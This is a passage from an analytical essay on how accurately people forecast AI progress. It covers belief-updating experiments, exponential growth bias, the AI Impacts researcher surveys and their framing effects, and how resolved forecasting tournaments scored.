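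Participants seem to choose the shortcut whose number looks most like the answer requested. In one variation, Fan and colleagues described firms by their long-run profitability, which was either 100 or 0, and asked for expected profitability instead of the probability that the firm was good. Participants moved their judgements by 31.0 points when they should have moved them by 23.9. In another variation, participants forecast the probability that revenue would rise, knowing that it always rose for good firms and never for bad ones. They moved their forecasts by only 13.6 points instead of 23.1, and the gap between the tasks almost disappeared. These groups had only 86 and 60 participants, but the results suggest that the wording of a question can turn overreaction into underreaction. Surveys that randomise their wording allow a similar comparison among AI researchers.

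The professional panel's forecasts of US growth show traces of the same shortcuts. Many forecasters left their number for the next quarter unchanged from one survey to the next, and a smaller group gave the latest growth rate as their forecast. This is weaker evidence of a fault than the experiment, since keeping last quarter's forecast is correct if there has been no useful news.

### Weak and strong evidence

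Whether people over- or underreact also depends on the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler told 500 people about two decks of cards. The green deck had more spades, and the purple deck had more diamonds by the same margin. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that it had picked each deck. If spades make up 51% of the green deck and 49% of the purple one, seeing a spade should raise the probability of green from 50% to 51%. If they make up 95% and 5%, seeing a spade should raise that probability to 95%.

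Earlier experiments of this type, with a single card or its equivalent, had not gone below 60%. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler used shares from just over 50% to about 95%. They measured the strength of the evidence as S = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the correct probability, and found that participants behaved on average as if it were

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76.

The formula gives the following answers.

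| Correct probability | Probability from the formula | Weight given to the evidence (correct = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64.1% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 75.5% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 88.1% | 0.7 |

Participants gave the weakest evidence more than twice the weight it deserved. The error was still tiny in percentage points, because evidence that weak should barely change anyone's estimate. With strong evidence, the weight was closer to correct, but the error in percentage points was much larger.

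The researchers propose that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they treat it as closer to average strength than it is. Someone with no idea of its strength would shift their estimate by the same amount every time, which is too far for weak evidence and not far enough for strong evidence. In support of this, the pattern was more pronounced in early rounds and among people who did badly on a short test of careful reasoning.

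This explanation makes the errors look less foolish. In one version of the researchers' model, a person applies Bayes' rule perfectly to an imprecise impression of the evidence. Her answers are still biased, because she could have worked out the right probability from the card counts. Giving her a calculator may help more than telling her to be more rational.

In a more natural setting, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each shot in an imaginary game. They gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the correct weight, as estimated from past games. They gave shots in the last quarter, which predict the winner much better, less than two-thirds of the correct weight.

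The same pattern appears where people have money at stake. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler studied more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so the researchers used the test that compares movement in beliefs with the reduction in uncertainty. They used the time left before the outcome as a rough measure of the strength of news, since today's news is weak evidence about the index in three months but strong evidence about the index tomorrow.

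A 2023 version of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* reports a regression of average movement on average uncertainty reduction. If traders were Bayesian, the constant would be 0 and the slope would be 1. The actual constant was above 0 and the slope was below 1, so prices moved too much when news was weak and too little when it was strong. Share option prices moved too much over the whole life of an option, but the excess movement disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. Option prices also depend on how much traders dislike risk, so they measure belief less directly than the answers about cards.

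### Extending a curve as if it were straight

People can also misjudge evidence that has no random variation. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to extend compounding series by intuition. One series was a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Five more years of the same growth would take it to about 22,000. They report that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, or less than about 2,200 for this series. Explaining exponential growth did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities. Psychologists and economists call this error exponential growth bias.

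Suppose the best AI system's time horizon has doubled every four months, from 15 minutes to 30 and then to 60. A forecaster sees that it has just risen by 30 minutes and predicts that it will keep rising by 30 minutes every four months.

| Months ahead | Doubling continues | Straight line | Error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 min | 90 min | 0.4 |
| 8 | 240 min | 120 min | 1.0 |
| 12 | 480 min | 150 min | 1.7 |

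Most people notice some of the curvature, so a less extreme forecaster might expect the increase to grow by 15 minutes each period. Her forecast for 12 months ahead would be 240 minutes, which is still too low by a factor of two.

Even as new results arrive, the first forecaster will keep underestimating progress if she always draws a straight line through the latest two. Her forecast for the same final date rises from 150 minutes to 240 and then 360, but the outcome is 480. At every date, her forecast for four months ahead is 25% too low. A Bayesian who thought doubling was possible would give that possibility more weight after each result, so the Bayesian's errors should shrink. Todd's mistake of thinking in percentage points has a similar effect on forecasts of test scores.

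Forecasters who extrapolate METR's doubling times avoid most of this difficulty because they work on a logarithmic scale. A low forecast isn't evidence of exponential growth bias if the forecaster had a reason to expect slower growth, such as a chip shortage.

### What this predicts for AI forecasts

If AI forecasters treat evidence as the card players did, they will move too little after a large breakthrough and too far after a minor release. The forecaster in the earlier example gives equal chances to a slow trend that leads to a score of 30% next year and a fast trend that leads to 70%, so she expects 50%. A breakthrough that is 19 times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one should raise her probability of the fast trend to 95% and her forecast to 68%. Under the formula from the card experiment, she would raise that probability only to 88% and forecast about 65%.

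A minor release that is only 51/49 times as likely on the fast trend should raise her forecast from 50% to 50.4%, but she would raise it to 50.8%. One such error is harmless, but minor releases are frequent. If some are slightly encouraging and others slightly disappointing, her forecasts will move up and down about twice as much as they should.

The experiment with firms suggests that people would instead overreact to breakthroughs. Participants often forecast as if the likelier hypothesis were certain, and a forecaster who did this would jump to 70%, slightly too far. The prediction that forecasters move too little is therefore better supported for judgements about the underlying pace of progress than for forecasts of the next score. It is hard to say which of these a date for AGI resembles more.

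None of these experiments can show that a particular published forecast overreacts or underreacts to news. The experimenters knew exactly how strong the evidence in the card game was, but nobody knows how much more likely a given AI breakthrough was on a fast trend than on a slow one. Suppose a forecaster raises her probability of the fast trend from 50% to 88%. If the breakthrough was 19 times as likely on the fast trend, the correct answer is 95% and she has moved too little. If it was three times as likely, the correct answer is 75% and she has moved too far.

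The results are also averages over people who differ a lot. In the experiment with firms, 24% of the judgements were overreactions, even though most were underreactions. Participants who often overreacted in one task were barely more likely to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.12. Someone who overreacts when forecasting test scores may not overreact when judging whether progress has sped up. Professional forecasters also have more time and experience than people answering questions online, and experience reduced the errors in the card game.

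A critic would also need to know which question the forecaster was trying to answer. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information*, Tony Fan says that understanding biased reactions outside the laboratory requires first knowing how people represent the problem to themselves. If a forecaster moves her AGI date from 2037 to 2034 after a new model comes out, a reader can't tell from the two dates alone whether she reconsidered how fast AI is improving or extended the latest results.

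## Dated predictions since the 1950s and surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers published dated predictions long before anyone surveyed them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the date error for chess was +29 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. As of 2026 they still cannot, so the date error for that prediction is at least +41 years.

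Famous failures are weak evidence about forecasters in general, because people remember them for having failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) used a broader collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, which often took some judgement because many predictions were vague.

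More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. This looks like a habit of choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year, but an unbiased forecaster who believes in a constant hazard rate would also keep giving the same number. Most people in the collection made only one prediction, so the pattern comes from different people in different decades and can't show that any of them failed to update.

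Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that expertise in AI doesn't help people predict when it will arrive. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, later found that this result came from using the wrong spreadsheet column, which recorded how people reached their predictions rather than whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her finding.

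When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, it found that people working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Self-selection could explain this even if they were no better informed, because someone who thinks general AI is centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on it. Publication also favors early dates, since a prediction of AI in twenty years makes a better article or book than a prediction of AI in two hundred. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the statements gave earlier dates, though the medians differed by less than a decade. The 95 dates are therefore probably earlier than researchers expected on average.

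### Booms and winters

Simon made his predictions during the first AI boom, before the two AI winters that began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Forecasters may be too optimistic in booms and more cautious in winters. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993, near the end of the second winter, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. His date was much better than Simon's, but he also chose it 28 years later, knowing that AI had not arrived by 1985.

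Errors in booms and winters can be compared even though nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. If all the predictions concern the same event, the unknown arrival date cancels out:

average error in booms − average error in winters = average date given in winters − average date given in booms.

Suppose predictors during the 1960s boom gave 1985 on average as the date AI would arrive, and predictors around 1990 gave 2020. The 1960s group's errors are then 35 years larger, whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2130. But about 25 of those years reflect the later group's starting date, since they had seen 25 more years pass without AI. Their expected wait was only about ten years longer, and a forecaster would also give a longer wait if she lowered her estimate of the hazard rate, the chance of AI arriving in a given year if it hasn't already, as time passed.

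A researcher would need predictions from several booms and several winters to separate the effect of a boom from the effect of time, but the collection has only about six predictions from before 1980. AI Impacts thought that these gave shorter waits than later ones, while the waits in predictions made before and after 2000 were similar. That fits an over-optimistic first boom, but about six predictions by people who knew one another are weak evidence. The later surveys can't separate the two effects either, because all four took place in the boom that began with deep learning in the early 2010s.

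### Four surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys avoid some of these problems. The organisers choose whom to invite, so the sample doesn't depend on who wanted to publish a date, and they ask almost the same questions each time. The latest survey took place in December 2024, but its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out only in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | Wait | 50% date, all occupations |
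|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

"All tasks" refers to the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and "all occupations" to the question about full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates for the first three surveys, and Portfolio gives those for 2024. AI Impacts' early summary of the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave 2059 instead of 2060.

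The early summary also described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The expected wait had shortened by that much, but six of the eight years were time that had passed since 2016. The forecast date hardly changed over those six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The change was statistically significant (p = 0.0001) among the respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities.

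The sudden move after years of stability is not too large for a Bayesian, though it may look like overreaction. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A constant hazard rate with the same median is a fair approximation, since it would give 10% by 2028. It implies a standard deviation of about 55 years and a variance of about 3,000. On the same assumption, the mean date moved about 19 years between the two surveys, and the square of that is only 361. A single forecaster this uncertain could rationally make several such revisions before HLMI arrived.

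The date for all occupations moved by 48 years at the same time, from 2164 to 2116, compared with 13 years for all tasks. The expected waits fell by almost the same proportion, 35% for all occupations and 37% for all tasks, as one would expect if researchers had concluded that progress was about one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

Nearer dates fit this reading fairly well. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later. A 37% cut in the wait would move a task five years away in 2022 about 0.8 years earlier, and one ten years away about 2.7 years earlier.

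Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys, but the predicted date for doing every task had moved earlier. It is hard to see what evidence would make most individual tasks look harder and the whole collection look easier.

Small choices in the analysis can also create or hide a revision. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives a median answer of 100 years for full automation of labour, or 2116. The table's date of 2136 comes from the averaged curves. Comparing the plain median from 2016 with the averaged curves from 2023 would suggest that the date hadn't changed, but using the averaged curves for both years moves it 20 years earlier.

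### Different people in each survey

In a panel, the same people answer every time, so the change in their average answer is the average of their revisions. In repeated samples,

change in the average = average revision + effect of different people answering.

The second term, the change in the field's makeup, can be large. Suppose the field is made up of two groups, one expecting a wait of 30 years and the other 60. If the first group's share of the field rises from 30% to 60%, the average forecast in a survey falls by nine years, from 51 to 42, even though nobody has changed their mind.

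Such groups may well exist in the real surveys. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so a change in the proportion of each group would move the combined date. Few people are known to have answered more than once; according to Asterisk, only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016.

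Grace and colleagues checked whether the 13-year shift came from inviting authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. Respondents from the four new venues gave similar answers to the rest. Most groups of researchers had also responded at similar rates. A gradual change in who works on AI is unlikely to explain a shift of 13 years in 16 months, so most of it probably came from researchers revising their forecasts. A change in respondents could more easily explain the five-year shift to 2042.

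Nonresponse can also bias a survey. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that 85% of those invited in 2023 had not answered, and that researchers who worry little about AI risk may have been less likely to open the survey. Similar response rates across countries or career stages don't rule this out, because the organisers don't know the opinions of people who never replied.

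Selection could bias the dates in either direction. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of a field may include too many people who are optimistic about its potential, which would make the dates too early. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If these researchers know more about the newest systems and expect faster progress, their underrepresentation makes the dates too late. The share of them missing from the sample may also have grown over time, which could affect the revisions too.

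Even if the mix of people stayed the same, repeated samples would not show how individuals update. Between 2016 and 2022, half the respondents might have moved their dates twenty years earlier and the other half nearly twenty years later, and the combined date would still have moved by only one year. Testing for Bayesian updating requires each person's sequence of probabilities, which the Forecasting Research Institute can collect because it surveys the same panel repeatedly.

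### All tasks or all occupations

The table's last column shows a fault that learning cannot explain. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to forecast when machines would outperform humans either at every task or in every occupation. The first group's forecast was 2047, and the second group's was 2116.

Because occupations consist of tasks, the chance of automating all occupations by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of automating all tasks, so the 50% date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. In the survey, the date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks.

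Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, and both groups answered in the same month and had seen the same AI progress, so neither had more evidence to learn from. A slow Bayesian might be wrong about both dates, but she would not give a date 69 years later because of the wording.

Grace and colleagues call the gap a framing effect only if the two questions refer to the same event. Respondents may have seen them as less closely connected, and the questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may remind people of obstacles that they overlook when they read "every task".

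Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. In principle, this could make the date for occupations later, since a war or a moratorium might prevent automation. A constant hazard rate that gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 implies a 93% chance by 2116. To bring that down to 50%, respondents would have had to believe that a disruption had about a 46% chance of preventing automation altogether. Even then, the chance by 2037 would be about 18%, compared with the 10% respondents gave. Fear of disruption therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

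Grace and colleagues also used a third method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years to reach human-level performance in a single area, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This calculation assumed a constant rate of progress, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and 17% said it had been faster in the first.

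Nobody answered both main questions, so the gap doesn't prove that any one respondent held contradictory beliefs. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked. The revisions still have some meaning, because the occupations question has produced later dates in all four surveys, and its effect largely cancels when one compares answers to the same question over time. The gap narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, mainly because all the predicted waits got shorter.

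### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the questions. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having reached a milestone. The others estimated the probability that AI would reach it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with clear beliefs should describe the same probability curve either way.

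In 2023, respondents to the first form gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while those given the second form, which listed fixed years, gave a 50% chance within 34. People given fixed years also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. They may have treated the list of years as a hint. Someone who sees 50 years among the choices may infer that it is a normal answer and save high probabilities for it.

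The published date combines the two forms. If AI Impacts had used only fixed probabilities, the headline date in 2023 would have been about 2040. With only fixed years, it would have been about 2057. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year move between surveys, but it doesn't explain that move, since both surveys used both forms. Even the longer of the two waits in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022 (Grace and colleagues use the unrounded figure).

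For anyone estimating bias, the framing results mean that the level of the survey dates is much less trustworthy than their direction of change.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can score the dates for HLMI yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and many of these have been reached. Scott Alexander, a writer on science and forecasting, scored them in 2023 for Asterisk. The median respondent had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right. He counted six milestones that came before their 50% dates and six that came after, and concluded that the experts had been "just right". Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

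The even split between six early and six late milestones is slightly misleading. Forecasts gave all six early ones a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, so by 2023 they could only count as early or undecided. A fairer method selects milestones by forecast date, regardless of whether they have happened.

The survey gave fifteen milestones a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, ten years after it was conducted. At a constant hazard rate, each had a 38% chance of arriving in the first seven years, so a well-calibrated forecaster should have expected about six of the fifteen to arrive by 2023, and six did.

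Nine other milestones were each given a 50% chance of arriving by a date before the end of 2022, so about half should have arrived on time. Only AI's victory over top poker players in 2019 clearly did. A system for grouping unfamiliar objects arrived about half a year late, two other milestones were a year late, and five, including folding laundry and winning at Angry Birds, had not happened by the time Alexander wrote. If the 50% forecasts were right and the milestones were independent, two or fewer would arrive on time about 9% of the time. The near-term forecasts may have been somewhat too optimistic, but the evidence is weak and depends on subjective decisions about when AI reached each milestone.

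A separate dispute concerned the accuracy of the forecasts. They earned a Brier score, or average squared error of the probabilities, of 0.21. One critic called this barely better than chance, because assigning 50% to everything gives 0.25. But the probabilities were fixed at 10%, 50% and 90%, so someone answering at random could not have done that. If the milestones happened or failed to happen regardless of the stated probability, an equal mixture of the three would score

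(0.81 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.81) / 6 ≈ 0.36.

The critic accepted the correction. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each probability equally often would expect a score of (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/3 ≈ 0.14, so the experts were a good deal better than random but clearly short of perfect. Multiplying all their predicted waits by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. This is evidence against a large bias toward early or late dates in the 2016 forecasts. Forecasts can be inaccurate about particular milestones without being too early or too late overall.

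### The 2022 respondents

The 2022 respondents look much worse on the same milestones. Alexander found that nine had happened earlier than these respondents expected and none had happened later. Eight of the nine happened before the date by which the respondents had given them only a 10% chance of happening.

The score of nine to zero means very little, because Alexander judged the forecasts when they were only about a year old. Nearly all the dates were still in the future, so few milestones could have been late. The eight surprises are better evidence, because a calibrated forecaster should see only about three of 32 milestones arrive before their 10% dates, even after all those dates have passed.

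But the nine arrivals were far from independent. ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed, achieved five of them at once. Respondents had expected these five to take four to ten years.

AI had already reached another three milestones when respondents answered. It had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Respondents also gave 2025 for two milestones that Alexander dates to 2021. Uncertainty about the future doesn't explain these errors, since the information was public. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things AI could already do. Alexander doubts that this is the whole explanation, because respondents gave similar dates for tasks that ChatGPT was about to perform.

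He suspects that people choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, such as three for an easy one and five to ten for a medium one. Someone who says five to ten years for a task that takes seven will seem right, but if she is asked again in the sixth year, she will give the same answer and be wrong. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number of years.

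As the hazard-rate calculations showed, a forecaster with a constant hazard rate would have moved the date six years later over six years, so a shift of three years is not itself a sign of poor updating. But the forecast date for poker moved eight years later even though AI had already reached that milestone, which shows that many of the respondents were not following this part of their own field. They were specialists answering about a wide range of tasks, and the correlation between the order in which they expected milestones and the order in which AI reached them was only 0.1 to 0.2.

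### A major open problem in mathematics

The 2024 survey may contain an even larger error. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

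In late October 2026 the result had still not been formally validated, and Todd wrote that validation could take several years. If the proof is correct, the date error will be −28 years. If it contains a serious gap, the Millennium question stays open and has no date error yet. In the AI newsletter *AI #189*, thezvi reported that OpenAI had also published solutions in October to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, along with many others. These solutions make it more plausible that AI can do original mathematics at this level, but they don't verify the Navier–Stokes proof, and the newsletter's account of them is not an independent check. Whether they satisfy the survey question depends on how literally one takes the comparison with the Millennium problems.

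If the September claim is correct, a forecaster with a constant hazard rate and a 50% date of 2054 would have given the milestone about a 4% chance of arriving within 21 months. That is a bad miss, though a possible one, and critics noticed this milestone because the miss was so large. The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks. If each had a 4% chance of arriving that early, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would normally see one or two such surprises. A fair score for the 2024 survey has to include the less dramatic tasks too.

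Experts surveyed in 2025 were more optimistic, though they disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. The 2024 respondents' median date implies about a 31% chance by 2040 if the hazard rate is constant, which is close to the more sceptical answers.

The two largest moves towards earlier dates among the 32 milestones between the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also in mathematics. The 50% date for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a difficult American university contest, moved from 2051 to 2027. The date for proving theorems good enough for a top journal moved from 2066 to 2037. Both changes came before ChatGPT. Researchers had evidently become more optimistic about AI's mathematical ability by then, yet in late 2024 they still expected AI to take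 another thirty years to solve a major open problem.

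## AI capability forecasts that have resolved

Since 2019, forecasters have answered several large sets of questions about what AI would score on a given test by a fixed date. The results leave less room for dispute than those of the AI Impacts surveys, where critics can argue about when AI first folded laundry well enough to count. Some forecasts were too high and others too low, depending on what was being forecast and who was forecasting.

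### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid Metaculus to run a prize tournament of 111 questions about AI progress over periods ranging from six months to more than six years. The questions covered scores on AI tests, computing power, the number of papers on AI topics, and economic figures such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the platform's combined forecasts were biased in one direction.

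Each forecast was a probability distribution, so Prieto could calculate how much of it lay below the actual result. A result at the median gives 0.5, and a result higher than 85% of the distribution gives 0.85. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If forecasters expect too little progress, too many values are close to 1.

Over all 69 questions, the values were spread evenly enough that a standard test found no bias. But with so few questions, that test detects a problem only if the observed and expected shares differ by about 16 percentage points somewhere in the distribution, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

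The average also hid errors in opposite directions. Forecasters expected too little progress on AI tests and too much growth in computing power and published papers. They slightly overestimated the economic figures, though not significantly. Some of the overestimated quantities are poor measures of AI progress. Several questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

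The forecasts were not very accurate, despite the prizes. About 70% of them beat a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but their average score was well below Metaculus's average for numerical questions. They were also overconfident. When a result fell below the median forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

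### The MATH and MMLU contests

Forecasters made a much larger error in a contest that began in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid the forecasting platform Hypermind for predictions of the best AI scores each June from 2022 to 2025. The tests included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

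For June 2022, the forecasters expected a top score of 12.7% on MATH, and the best system scored 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. On the log-odds scale, the results exceeded the forecasts by 1.94 and 0.44. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on another test in the contest, which measured how well systems resist deliberately misleading images.

Steinhardt had been surprised too, and he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. By his scoring, his forecasts and those on Metaculus were well calibrated in the second year, while Hypermind's were again too low on MMLU.

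### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* presents the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025.

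| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | Occurred |
| Probability given to the MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | Occurred |
| Probability given to the result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Occurred |
| Probability given to AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Occurred |
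| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Superforecasters and experts both expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. In both fields, superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. General caution about new technology would explain the superforecasters' lower expectations better than a blind spot specific to AI.

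If the four AI questions were independent, the chance of all four results would be 1 in 500 on the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. But the results all came from progress in the same kind of AI. In the extreme case, where the less likely results never occur without the more likely ones, the chance of all four is the chance of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. The evidence against the superforecasters' AI forecasts is therefore reasonably good, but the experts could have been unlucky.

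Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not outperform the trend rule.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

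From late 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They expected very fast progress, with half predicting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error, points | Error, log-odds |
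|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3, a model announced while the survey was open.

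To test for bias, we compare the average log-odds error with how much the errors vary. The average is 0.27, and the standard deviation is 0.68. The test statistic is

t = 0.27 / (0.68/√4) ≈ 0.8.

With four observations, t would have to be above 3.18 or below −3.18 to be significant at the 5% level, so we can't reject zero bias. But the test is very weak, because the average error would have to be about 1.08 to reach significance, which is like forecasting 50% each time and seeing a result of 75%. The four results also depend on many of the same AI models, which weakens the evidence further.

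A fifth test, RE-Bench, measures performance on AI research tasks on a scale where human experts score 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Including RE-Bench, four of the five errors were positive, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 37.5% of the time.

These forecasts were also more accurate than assuming no change from the starting scores. Their squared log-odds errors on the four tests scored as percentages were 83% smaller.

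The errors have other causes besides misjudging what AI could do. Some respondents expected companies not to publish high scores on Cybench, because these would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the forecast was too high, and faulty questions may have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of the problems. But in February 2026, an OpenAI audit found that about 82 of the 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that had not seen those problems in training could hardly score above 84%, so a forecast of 88% was nearly impossible to meet.

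Forecasts of AI's effects outside these tests were worse. Respondents underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion by the end of 2025 when it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024. Epoch AI later put revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. Applied to the later figure, the same growth would have given about $22 billion and roughly halved the error, measured in doublings. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by a factor of about 4.8 in a year.

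AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The rise for weapons was the main surprise, since many respondents had doubted that AI could help novices much in making them. OpenAI decides these levels, so respondents had to predict its decisions as well as its models' abilities.

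### Intervals that are too narrow

A median forecast can be unbiased even if the forecaster is far too sure of it. Some AI Digest respondents gave 80% intervals, which should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Across the five AI tests, 81% of the intervals contained it, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Only 58% of the revenue intervals did, so these respondents were much too certain about revenue.

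Readers of AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini did worse. In late 2024 he asked them to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% intervals. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would outscore in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) found in *AI forecasting retrospective* that no possible answer falls within more than half of the intervals for that question.

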